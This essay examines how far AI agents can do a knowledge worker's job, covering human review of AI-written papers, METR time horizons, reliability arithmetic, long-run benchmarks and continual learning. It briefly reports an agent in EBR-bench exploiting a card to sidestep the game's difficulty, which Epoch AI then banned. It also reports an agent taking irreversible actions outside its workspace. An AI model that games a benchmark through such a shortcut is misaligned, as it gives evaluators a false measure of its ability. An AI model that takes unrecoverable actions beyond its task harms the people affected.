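Open-ended work may have no tests to run and no reference answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to address this by using unusually well-informed judges. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power to write its own paper on each question. A researcher who wrote the corresponding human paper then reviewed each AI paper as if for the conference.

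The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In one, the agent looked for a way to detect when the data a model is working on no longer resembles the data it learned from. It tried several signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both reviewers also found the papers very hard to read.

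An automated test would have found far fewer problems. The agents had read the literature, repaired broken computing setups, run hundreds of experiments and supplied code that reproduced every result. They had also been honest, dropping attractive claims that their experiments didn't support. The reviewers even thought the agents' early ideas resembled their own. The problems were in decisions that no program was checking, such as abandoning an idea after testing it on a few hand-picked examples.

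AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults, including the hand-picked examples, but listed them among a lot of minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats, although they needed to start again. Their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision, but its usual verdict, "weak reject", was milder than those of the human reviewers. One outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. Listing faults well is therefore not enough, because someone still has to recognise which ones make the paper unacceptable.

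*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (October 2026) reports more favourable results, but its grading is weaker. It describes five papers for which an agent chose the question and did the work. AI reviewers judged them good enough, or nearly so, for a workshop, but not for a main conference. The reviewers read only the papers, and nobody had checked their standards against human decisions. Given the bathroom example, that is a reason to treat their verdicts as a rough ranking at most.

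### Are human judges too harsh?

Human verdicts have problems too. People may dislike work because they know an AI made it, apply standards that human work would also fail, or disagree with each other.

Reviewers disagree about whether work is acceptable. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. As Kirgis and colleagues recount, the committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. Reviewers for the Remote Labor Index seem far more consistent, agreeing 94.4% of the time on whether the AI's work was acceptable. But almost all the AI work failed when the benchmark launched, and two reviewers who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree 94% of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how consistently reviewers judge close calls, and Mazeika and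 colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI work improved.

The team also audited every AI deliverable that reviewers had accepted, to catch work that had passed by mistake. Such an audit can lower an AI's score but not raise it. Reviewers also know which deliverable is the reference. The professional's work sets the standard, so the index has no human baseline showing how often a second freelancer would meet it.

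METR's later study deals with these worries best. METR hid who wrote the code and also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They rated the average human change as 90% of the way to being acceptable, so here too the average score was high despite many rejections.

Human judges are harsh, or at least unpredictable, so a raw acceptance rate makes AI look worse than it is. METR corrects for this by dividing each model's rate by 68%. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 50%. The correction reduces the average gap between test scores and merge rates from 35 percentage points to 24, which means the judges accounted for about a third of the apparent gap.

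Even this comparison favours the human code in some ways. The maintainers may have recognised some of it, and it had already been through review, whereas the AI's code was a first attempt. In other ways the comparison favours the AI. For example, METR told maintainers to ignore missing tests. The 68% is also uncertain because there were only four maintainers.

Kirgis and colleagues had no human baseline, and their reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The reviewers had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. Still, the scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 were clear rejections, which mean more than narrow ones would, given how often conference committees disagree. Both papers also broke the conference's page limit, which would have been enough to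 rule them out. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol ran into most of the same problems. I think the verdicts on these two papers are right, but two papers can't show how often AI research would fail, and newer models have come out since.

GDPval's harshness comes more from its method than from its judges. OpenAI asked other experts to review GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's. They rated about 29% of it as unfit for use, including roughly 3% that would have been catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. In 23% of cases they thought the model's work was better, which is about what the usual disagreement between experts would produce. Most of the remainder was acceptable but weaker than the human's.

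GPT-5's win rate in OpenAI's cost analysis was 39%, so it lost at most 61% of comparisons. If 29% of those losses were unfit for use, about 18% of all its work was unusable. Perhaps four-fifths of its work was therefore usable, even though it beat professionals less than half the time. The usable share would be lower if some of its winning entries were also unfit for use.

### Somebody has to check

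In a company, grading is part of the cost of using AI. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that a GDPval task takes a professional 404 minutes on average, and that checking a model's attempt takes 109. Suppose a professional lets the model try once, checks the result, and redoes the whole task if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's working time, R the checking time, w the chance that the work is good enough, and H the time the professional needs to do it alone. GPT-5 took only four or five minutes, about 90 times faster than a person. But with w at 39%, the whole process took about 360 minutes, which is just 1.12 times faster.

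This somewhat understates the model's usefulness, since it counts every loss as unusable and assumes that nobody can repair a flawed draft. If w were 85%, close to the best win-or-tie rate in May, and the times stayed the same, the process would be about 2.3 times faster. As long as a person spent 109 minutes checking each result, the process could be at most 3.7 times faster (404 divided by 109), even if the model's work were always good enough.

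Managers don't spend that long on every report from an analyst they trust. To trust an AI in the same way, they would need to know how often it makes serious mistakes. A catastrophic error in a report that nobody checks could do far more harm than the time saved is worth.

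## Long tasks and reliability

The longer an AI can work without spoiling the result, the less often a manager has to check its work. A junior analyst's Monday report takes a morning, but a new forecasting spreadsheet takes weeks, and a wrong assumption in the first week could ruin everything built on it. The best-known measure of AI performance on longer tasks is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes.

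### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Another, making a program for testing stock trades run about 30 times faster, takes a person eight hours.

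METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 21 tasks it had to rely on researchers' estimates. Each AI agent then tried every task about eight times, and METR counted each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, it fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to each agent's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 80%. Because the curve depends on the logarithm of t, going from one hour to two is the same step as going from ten hours to twenty.

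A model's time horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the AI can run. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds in about half of its attempts at two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

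### From two seconds to a working week

In the original results, GPT-2 (2019) had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 (2025) had one of 110 minutes. Over those six years, the best models' 50% horizon doubled about every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizons doubled at almost the same rate but were four to six times shorter.

Progress then sped up, and METR began to run out of hard tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours (95% confidence interval: 5.3 to 66 hours) for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The suite contained only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and METR had often estimated how long these take humans rather than measuring it. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least once. In May 2026, METR added an early result for Claude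 Mythos Preview and warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

METR published an updated measurement in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks for this update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is more than 20 times o3's horizon.

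The growth in METR's time horizons is better established than their exact lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But people differ a lot in speed, and if METR's testers were consistently fast or slow by a typical amount, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. A horizon of 40 hours might then be 17 hours, or 92. METR also leaves failed human attempts out of its averages, and including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

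Only 286 of the 558 human attempts (51%) on the longer tasks in the original study succeeded, although some people may have given up early. A 50% success rate for a model on long tasks is therefore less poor than it sounds.

Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs to estimate how difficulty rises with the time a task takes a human, instead of assuming the form of that relationship. Difficulty hardly changed between two minutes and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. So it was much easier for a model to go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. AIs could therefore have improved by quite different amounts in years when the horizon grew equally fast.

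### A constant chance of failure

A 50% success rate would be unacceptable for most of the analyst's work, so an employer needs to know what a horizon implies about other lengths and other success rates. Toby Ord offers a very simple answer in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of a task, where an hour means an hour of human work. If it gets through one hour with probability s, it gets through t hours with probability s^t. The 50% horizon h is the point at which s^h equals one half, so the chance of finishing a task of length t is

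2^(−t/h)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with the horizon as the half-life. An agent with an eight-hour horizon gets through any single hour about 92% of the time. It finishes an eight-hour task half the time, a 16-hour task a quarter of the time, and an unbroken 40-hour project about 3% of the time (2⁻⁵).

To finish eight hours of work 99% of the time, an agent would need a horizon of about 550 hours, or nearly 14 working weeks. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow from 40 hours to 550 in a little over a year.

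Ord proposed the formula for METR's tasks, where it fits fairly well, and left open whether it would fit other kinds of work. The formula is most plausible for a long chain of steps in which one mistake ruins everything after it. Even on METR's tasks, it doesn't match the curve's shape exactly. A constant failure rate implies that the 80% horizon is about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found it was between a quarter and a sixth as long.

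This difference matters a lot away from the middle of the curve. The table compares the two formulas for an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours, using a logistic curve on which the 80% horizon is one fifth as long.

| Human time for the task | Success, constant failure rate | Success, logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 96% | 92% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 77% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 3% | 20% |
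| 160 hours | About one in a million | 7% |

Under the logistic curve, the agent does better on long projects and worse on short tasks than under Ord's formula. To reach 99% on an eight-hour day, it would need a horizon of roughly 1,660 hours, compared with 550 under Ord's formula. METR hasn't measured success rates that high. It says measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. Existing data therefore can't show which estimate is closer.

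The most likely reason for the flatter curve is that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. GPT-5 always succeeded on some two-hour tasks and always failed on others, which wouldn't happen if every hour of work carried the same risk. An agent's successes on very long tasks may come mainly from tasks that happen to suit it.

### Succeeding again, and trying again

The analyst has to produce the sales report every Monday. Researchers who test agents use pass^k to mean the chance that an agent succeeds at a task k times in a row. If the attempts are independent, the chances multiply, as they do for the separate requirements in a rubric. An agent that succeeds at a daily task 99% of the time therefore has only an 8% chance of completing a year of 250 working days without a failure.

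Real results can be more consistent than this. In a simplified version of GPT-5's record, the model always succeeds on a third of tasks, always fails on another third, and succeeds half the time on the rest, for an average of 50%. It would succeed three times in a row on 37.5% of tasks, compared with 12.5% if it had a 50% chance on every task. An employer could find out which tasks it always gets right and assign it only those.

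However, retrying helps less with the mixture. Three attempts would produce at least one success on 62.5% of tasks, compared with 87.5% for coin tosses, because the model always fails a third of the tasks. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least once, but only four reliably.

Retries also work only if someone notices that an attempt has failed. If the 40-hour project is split into five eight-hour stages, each with a 50% chance of success, the agent has a 3% chance of finishing it without retries. With up to five attempts at each stage and a perfect checker that sends bad work back, the chance rises to 85%. But if the checker misses one failure in five, the chance is only about 40%, even with unlimited attempts, because some bad work gets through and the next stage builds on it.

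So the 3% figure assumes that any mistake makes the whole task fail, and that neither the agent nor anyone else checks its work. Models have become better at recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues looked at 31 failed runs by an early version of GPT-4 and found that in 12 of them it kept repeating an action that hadn't worked. A later model, o1, did this in only 2 of 32 failed runs, although it gave up too early in half of the 32.

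An agent is then limited by how well it can check its work. Software often comes with tests that an agent can run after every change. But an agent designing a ring or a bathroom would stop revising too soon if it relied on a judge as lenient as the Center for AI Safety's automated one.

Some mistakes also can't be undone by trying again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two of them, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside its workspace. The task was long by number of actions, but most of the risk was in those two. Similarly, an AI analyst could rewrite a forecast ten times in private without doing any harm, but it couldn't undo emailing the wrong figures to the sales director.

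### Why longer isn't always harder

Time horizons are useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. This mostly holds for METR's software tasks, but not for the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. When the Center for AI Safety grouped those projects by how long they had taken professionals, the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer. It concluded that a time horizon would describe the results badly, and kept the automation rate as its main measure.

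The projects differ in so many ways that we can't learn much about them from their length. Current models can't playtest a real-time video game, which a professional can do quickly, but they may take minutes to make a digital picture that takes a person hours. Length could still matter within one kind of work. Perhaps long animations are harder for AI than short ones, but the pattern disappears when animations are grouped with spreadsheets and sound effects. The best model had only 38 successes out of 240, which is too few to test this properly for each kind of work.

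Mertens and colleagues have much more data, and their tasks are closer to office work. They took tasks from O*NET that people can do at least partly in text, wrote realistic examples of each, and gave them to more than 40 models. People with experience in the job rated each answer from 1 to 9 and reported how long the task would take a person, mostly between 20 minutes and ten hours. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least 7, the rating for work a manager would find just good enough to use without edits.

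Success rates fell as tasks got longer, but very slowly. Making a task ten times as long lowered the predicted success rate from 60% to about 52%. On the logistic curve used in the table above, the same change would lower it to 17%, and with a constant failure rate, to 0.6%. The slope also varied by occupation. In about a quarter of the job families, success clearly fell with length, and in the others the researchers couldn't distinguish the slope from zero.

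When the slope is that flat, a horizon in hours is not a helpful summary. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the success rate of leading models on tasks of three to four hours rose from about 50% to 65%. Expressed as a 50% horizon, that solid improvement becomes a jump from a few hours to a week. If the overall curve held at every length, the 80% horizon would be about 30,000 times shorter than the 50% horizon, or around five seconds for a model with a 50% horizon of a week.

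Mertens and colleagues suggest that the slope may differ between the two kinds of task because it reflects how many steps depend on earlier ones. Fixing a complicated program means finding one fault, repairing it and discovering the next. A long report may take a person all day mainly because there is a lot to write, and a weak paragraph near the start doesn't ruin the later ones. Mertens and colleagues' standard for success is also more forgiving than an automated test, and their raters estimated the human times from experience. The people who wrote the examples had also already turned each piece of work into a clear request, which may have removed much of what makes a week-long task hard.

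When the curve is flat, giving an AI shorter tasks hardly raises its success rate, which is bad news for anyone who wants a very reliable AI soon. Mertens and colleagues project that, if recent progress continues, success rates on most text-based tasks will reach 80% to 95% by 2029, and that near-perfect work will take several years longer.

Horizons also differ between fields. METR found that horizons in several other domains grew similarly but had very different lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. In its 2025 comparison, horizons for visual computer use, in which a model works from what it sees on a screen, were far shorter than those for software. A remote worker who programs well but struggles with an unfamiliar expenses website has at least two horizons, and how much help they need may depend on the shorter one.

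The November update showed a similar split between work that a program can check and work that needs judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Horizons on a company's own work

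OpenAI has measured its agents' performance on its own staff's research and engineering work, which is closer to a job than a test suite is. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on models in training, but failed on 75% of complex programming tasks for the software that runs finished models.

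This horizon is much shorter than a working week. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at 80% success, using a general index of AI capability to estimate how the same models would do on METR's tasks. The estimated horizons are 33 times longer than the horizon for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times longer than the one for Google's. Naam concludes that forecasts based on METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do in practice.

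The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. METR didn't measure the longer horizons in this comparison, and an 80% horizon is very sensitive to impossible or badly described tasks. If nobody could complete a fifth of the requests inside a company, even a perfect worker would have no 80% horizon. Naam discusses this objection. Companies also give their agents the work that staff want help with, which may be harder than the average task of that length.

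The direction fits METR's earlier evidence. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether conditions change during the task. They found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But success improved at about the same rate on messier tasks as on cleaner ones, so messiness seems to delay progress more than stop it.

### Runs that last for weeks

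Some benchmarks test sustained work directly. MirrorCode, which Epoch AI built with METR, requires a model to rebuild 25 existing programs without seeing their source code or getting human help. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the hardest would take an engineer weeks or months without AI. One attempt at one of the largest ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. The best model in June, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 56% of the benchmark.

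An agent that drifted off course within a few hours couldn't do this, and GPT-4 drifted within minutes. But the work suits an AI unusually well, because the original program is a complete description of what to build. The agent can run it on any input and compare the correct output with that of its own program. A commenter on Epoch AI's announcement objected that most of the programs are collections of standard functions, which a model can write one at a time. On that view, the 19-day run was a large number of short tasks, each with a reliable check. But a good deal of paid programming can be divided up in the same way.

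Vending-Bench tests almost the opposite combination. An agent tries to make money running a simulated vending-machine business, ordering stock and setting prices. Each decision is simple, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. If people think at 100 tokens a minute, as Aschenbrenner assumes, that is more than a year and a half of full-time human thought. The hard part is staying consistent, for example remembering that an order is already on its way and not paying for it twice.

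The scoring is also closer to how work is judged in a job. A vending business that runs out of cola on Tuesday can restock on Wednesday and still make a profit for the month, whereas a program that fails its tests gets no credit. The run is therefore not a single task of several thousand hours with one chance of success. Real AI-run shops, with human suppliers and customers, are a harder version of the same test.

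### A horizon in hours and a job that lasts years

It would be wrong to apply Ord's formula to a whole year of work. An AI with a 40-hour horizon would have almost no chance of completing 1,800 hours without a fatal mistake, but a human analyst would probably fail the same test. Last Friday the analyst found an error in a two-week-old forecast, corrected it, told the people affected and carried on with the job.

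Under METR's definition of a task, solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could share the work. By that rule, a year of weekly reports is about 50 short tasks. Cotra suspects that most very large projects can also be divided, and that very few tasks take a year in the way that fixing a simple bug takes an hour. If so, AIs that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on a project of any size, with some of them assigning pieces of the work to the others.

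She doubts this would fully work. People on a long project benefit from understanding all of it, including things that never get into the written plan, and dividing a six-month project into pieces that strangers could do might itself take two months. One of her colleagues at METR has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need, which leaves out time added only because one person has to do everything in sequence.

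For a continuing job, the number of failures in a year is more informative than the chance of having none. If the failure rate is constant, an agent makes one serious mistake for every 1.44 × h hours of work on average. If somebody repairs each mistake and work continues, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would make about 31 in an 1,800-hour year, or one every seven working days. An agent with a 550-hour horizon would make about two. A manager might accept two serious mistakes a year from an analyst, but if there were 31, someone would have to check nearly everything unless the AI found most of them itself before anyone relied on the work.

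Even these figures apply only to work like METR's, and the hours are how long tasks take skilled people who have never seen the project before. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on METR's own code, outside contractors took between five and 18 times as long to fix a problem as the staff who maintained it, and AI performance matched what the contractors' times would predict. At that ratio, a task that takes an outsider 40 hours would take someone who already knows the job two to eight hours. The analyst also started as an outsider but has had eight months to learn the job.

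## Context and learning on the job

Eight months in the job have taught the analyst things that nobody would think to put in a brief:

- Where things are: the price list in the database is out of date, and a colleague in sales keeps the current one in a spreadsheet.
- Whom to ask: the warehouse supervisor answers questions about returns within minutes, but the shared inbox takes a week.
- What people have tried: the company offered free delivery two years ago and stopped because customers ordered six chairs and sent back five.
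- What the manager dislikes: reports that open with a page of caveats come back with the page crossed out.

To catch up, an AI would have to find information in the files, infer what nobody wrote down, and remember what it learned. A model could be good at one of these and bad at another. For example, if it read every old message, it would find a missing spreadsheet, but it might not see what a set of crossed-out pages had in common. Or it might notice the pattern on Monday and forget it by Thursday.

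### Information already in the files

The invented projects in APEX-Agents came with cluttered files. *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) introduced a messier test in June. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had experts build four multi-week projects in fields such as product management and corporate strategy. The projects contain 91 tasks and nearly 2,000 files, including more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, some of which contradict each other. Typical deliverables are financial models and board presentations.

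The 91 tasks are private, but Artificial Analysis' *AA Briefcase Lite* gives an example from a similar project, in which the agent has to write an overview of New Zealand's egg market. One check is whether the overview splits the market into four sales channels, including retail grocery and food service, with a figure for each. To pass, the agent has to combine information from an interview with an industry expert and several days of Slack messages.

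Each deliverable gets a rubric of yes-or-no checks. Judges also compare it with another model's deliverable, once for the quality of the analysis and once for presentation. Artificial Analysis combines all three results into an Elo score.

Claude Fable 5 scored highest at launch, at about $31 a task, but it passed every check on only 3% of tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model passed more than half the checks. The launch article gives no score for human professionals, who would probably miss some checks too.

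Difficulty searching the files explains only part of this. The stronger models failed about 45% of the checks that needed nothing beyond the prompt, and about 60% of those that needed five or more files. Checks that need many files may also be harder in other ways, so the 15-point difference may overstate the difficulty of searching. Weaker models often missed files or handed in nothing usable, while the stronger ones more often left out a requirement, sometimes one hidden in the files.

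Models have improved since June. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, with an Elo score of 1,811, followed by Opus 5.5 with 1,796 and Fable 5.2 with 1,781. The margins of error for neighbouring models overlap. Opus 5, released in July, has 1,653, and Fable 5 is no longer among the top 15 entries. But Elo scores only compare models with each other, so the leaderboard doesn't show how far the 3% has risen.

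Although the projects in AA-Briefcase last for weeks, a model starts each task without its own earlier work. The benchmark therefore tests whether an AI can find information in a company's files, but provides little evidence of whether it would remember that information the following week.

### Information that nobody wrote down

GDPval tasks normally include all the context needed to complete them. To test performance with less context, Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Experts graded GPT-5's work as worse than with the full requests, and the model struggled in particular to work out the missing context. These results can't be compared with GDPval's main scores because the team used an earlier version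 of the tasks.

Some of the missing details, such as the data, were still in the files, where a thorough search could have found them. A preference about format may not have been recorded anywhere, so GPT-5 had to guess what someone in that occupation would want. A person would probably also have done worse with the short requests, but Patwardhan and colleagues report no human scores for them. GPT-5 is also now more than a year old. The test didn't let GPT-5 ask for clarification, as the analyst did when the manager wanted "something on whether the discounts are working" and the analyst asked which discounts. Tests with simulated colleagues let an AI ask such questions.

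An AI can also infer unwritten facts by trying things. One test in *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) uses a database of product reviews with deliberately obscure labels. Prices are in whole cents for electronics and in dollars for other products, and nothing in the database explains this. An agent has to answer 40 questions, with up to 15 exploratory queries for each, and it scores higher for using fewer. If it works out the price rule on the second question, it doesn't have to work it out again for the remaining 38.

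Halfway through, the database's tables get new names and some columns get a new format, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. The same thing happened to the analyst when the warehouse adopted a new return code. Asawa and colleagues often saw models form a mistaken belief early on and stick to it, even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

### Patel's objection

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast about AI, thinks models can't replace employees mainly because they can't retain what they learn. He had spent over a hundred hours building AI tools to tidy up transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. These short, self-contained language tasks should suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things themselves and thinking about what his audience likes.

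He argues that a model may start out better than the average person, but its user is stuck with that starting level. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt. When the student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes got.

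Models learn within a session. When Patel wrote an essay with one, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs were bad, so he rewrote them and showed it his versions. After that it began to make good suggestions. When the session ended, the model lost everything it had picked up about his style.

On this view, a good first attempt is weak evidence that an AI would make a good hire. Patel guessed that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. A co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* mostly agreed in a comment on the essay, but put this milestone at the end of 2028 because they expected AI to be speeding up AI research by then.

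### Four ways to carry experience forward

Developers have several ways to carry experience from one task to the next. The simplest is long context, which keeps the whole history in the model's input. Nothing is lost until the history outgrows the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. The software then has to replace older material with a summary, which is called compaction. Patel complains that Anthropic's coding agent would sometimes undo an improvement they had worked hard on together because the summary had left out the reason for it.

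With written notes, the model chooses what to record and reads its notes before the next task. Retrieval stores facts outside the model and uses software to find those that seem relevant and add them to the input. It can hold far more than a context window, but the search can miss relevant facts. For example, a fact filed under "return codes" might not come up when the manager asks whether the new desks are faulty. Further training adjusts the model's internal parameters using examples or feedback from the job.

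Asawa and colleagues compared versions of the first three on six kinds of work, including sales forecasting, fixing software and poker. A high score could simply mean that the model was good at the work to begin with, so they also ran each system with its memory wiped before every problem. They then calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

For example, a system that scores 40 out of 100 from a fresh start and 55 with experience has a gain of 25%, because it improved by 15 of the 60 points still available.

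| Method | What the model sees at the next problem | Gain with GPT-5.4 | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | The full history | 20.1% | 25.4% |
| Written notes | Notes it has kept and revised | 7.8% | 18.2% |
| Retrieval (Mem0) | The ten stored facts that match best | 20.2% | – |
| Playbook (ACE) | A list of lessons, updated after each problem | 8.6% | – |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain long context beats systems designed for memory. It did beat notes and the playbook, but retrieval did just as well with GPT-5.4, and the margins of error are wide (±9.1 points for GPT-5.4 with its full history). Even the best system, Sonnet 4.6 with its full history, learned almost nothing on three of the six kinds of work.

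The sequences were only tens of problems long, which favours long context. By Aschenbrenner's rule of thumb of 100 tokens a minute, a million-token context window holds about 167 hours of thought, or about a month of full-time work. After eight months in the analyst's job, an AI would have to rely on summaries, notes or retrieval for most of what it had learned.

Further training doesn't have this limit, and it is closest to what Patel says is missing. He doubts it would work, because someone would have to build a special training exercise for each small part of a job. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagreed in another reply to the essay. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and that training could do the same for a model. He thinks models are worse at this because they need more examples and judge their own work less reliably,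 but that both problems are shrinking. He also thought that most useful work in 2025 was limited by something other than learning, such as models getting confused. If so, learning should matter more now that models get confused less often.

Further training can overwrite what a model already knows, a problem researchers found in neural networks in 1989. Asawa and colleagues didn't test further training, and the other benchmarks discussed here also leave the model's parameters fixed, so their results can't show whether Greenblatt is right.

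### Thirty games of Earthborne Rangers

A board game gives a cleaner test of learning than office work, because a model can play it repeatedly under the same rules. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes EBR-bench, a benchmark in which models play Earthborne Rangers. In this game, a player explores a wilderness and completes up to 21 objectives. Epoch AI chose it partly because it is obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised good strategies. A person takes two to four hours to play through the part of the game that EBR-bench uses.

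The models got the rulebook, a card database and a map. They played 10 or 30 games, could take notes, and knew that only the last fifth of the games would count. Over 30 games, the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat, far below an expert's 20 objectives. Newer models did somewhat better than those from a year earlier, but only because they started with higher scores.

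The models kept making the same basic mistake of losing too many cards to "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck. The in-game day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round this way, random play loses 3.5, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1. The models also tried few different decks, although the best deck may score twice as much as the worst. When Epoch AI gave the models an experienced player's advice, they completed between 2 and 3.5 more objectives, and a more detailed guide later helped more. This suggests that the models could make some use of good notes, although they weren't writing good notes themselves.

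Those results are now out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the best models since GPT-6 Astra score above the median person on average and occasionally match the best person. The people were 13 paid volunteers with varying experience of games, who each had up to ten playthroughs.

Some of this improvement comes from learning. Epoch AI now compares a model's best score in the last two of ten games with its best score when it plays only two games and has to score well immediately. In July the difference was around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was completing five more objectives after the longer run in one setting, and other leading models were completing two to three more. Epoch AI attributes this to better notes. It also tried runs of 18 games but stopped because the extra games had little effect, which suggests that the models do their learning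 early in a run.

EBR-bench probably underestimates what models could learn. An outside audit in July found that agents' notes contained contradictions and many irrelevant anecdotes, and it recommended making the agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI refused because keeping good notes is part of the ability it wants to measure. That seems right for a drop-in worker, since a manager doesn't expect to organise a new analyst's notes.

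Epoch AI also had to ban one card from the game, because Astra, like the best human player, had worked out how to use it to avoid much of the difficulty. A single trick like this can produce a high score without the player having learned much else about the game, though an employer would often be delighted with an analyst who found such a shortcut.

### Learning with more feedback

Opus 4.8, which learned nothing from 30 board games, did learn in ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of 134 tasks in areas such as software, science and professional work. An agent can spend at least 12 hours on each task. On 17 of the tasks, ByteDance's researchers compared one continuous 12-hour run with six separate attempts totalling 12 hours. Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 points out of 100 in the continuous run, but only 36.1 when they kept the best of the six attempts. Both methods allowed the same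 amount of time to get lucky, so the 6.9-point difference comes from experience.

A larger context window also helped, even though Opus 4.8 could save files with either window size. On 42 tasks, it scored higher with a million-token window than with a 200,000-token one, by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve.

The most likely reason for the contrast with EBR-bench is feedback. In EdgeBench, an agent can submit its work repeatedly, and a hidden judge returns a score or a diagnosis each time. One GPT-5.5 agent made 224 submissions while reconstructing a gravitational-wave signal, and 27 of them noticeably improved its best score. The analyst's manager comments on a report perhaps once a week, and "this isn't quite it" is much less informative than a score for each component. The EdgeBench agent also learns within a single task, so it never has to recognise that a lesson from one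 task applies to another.

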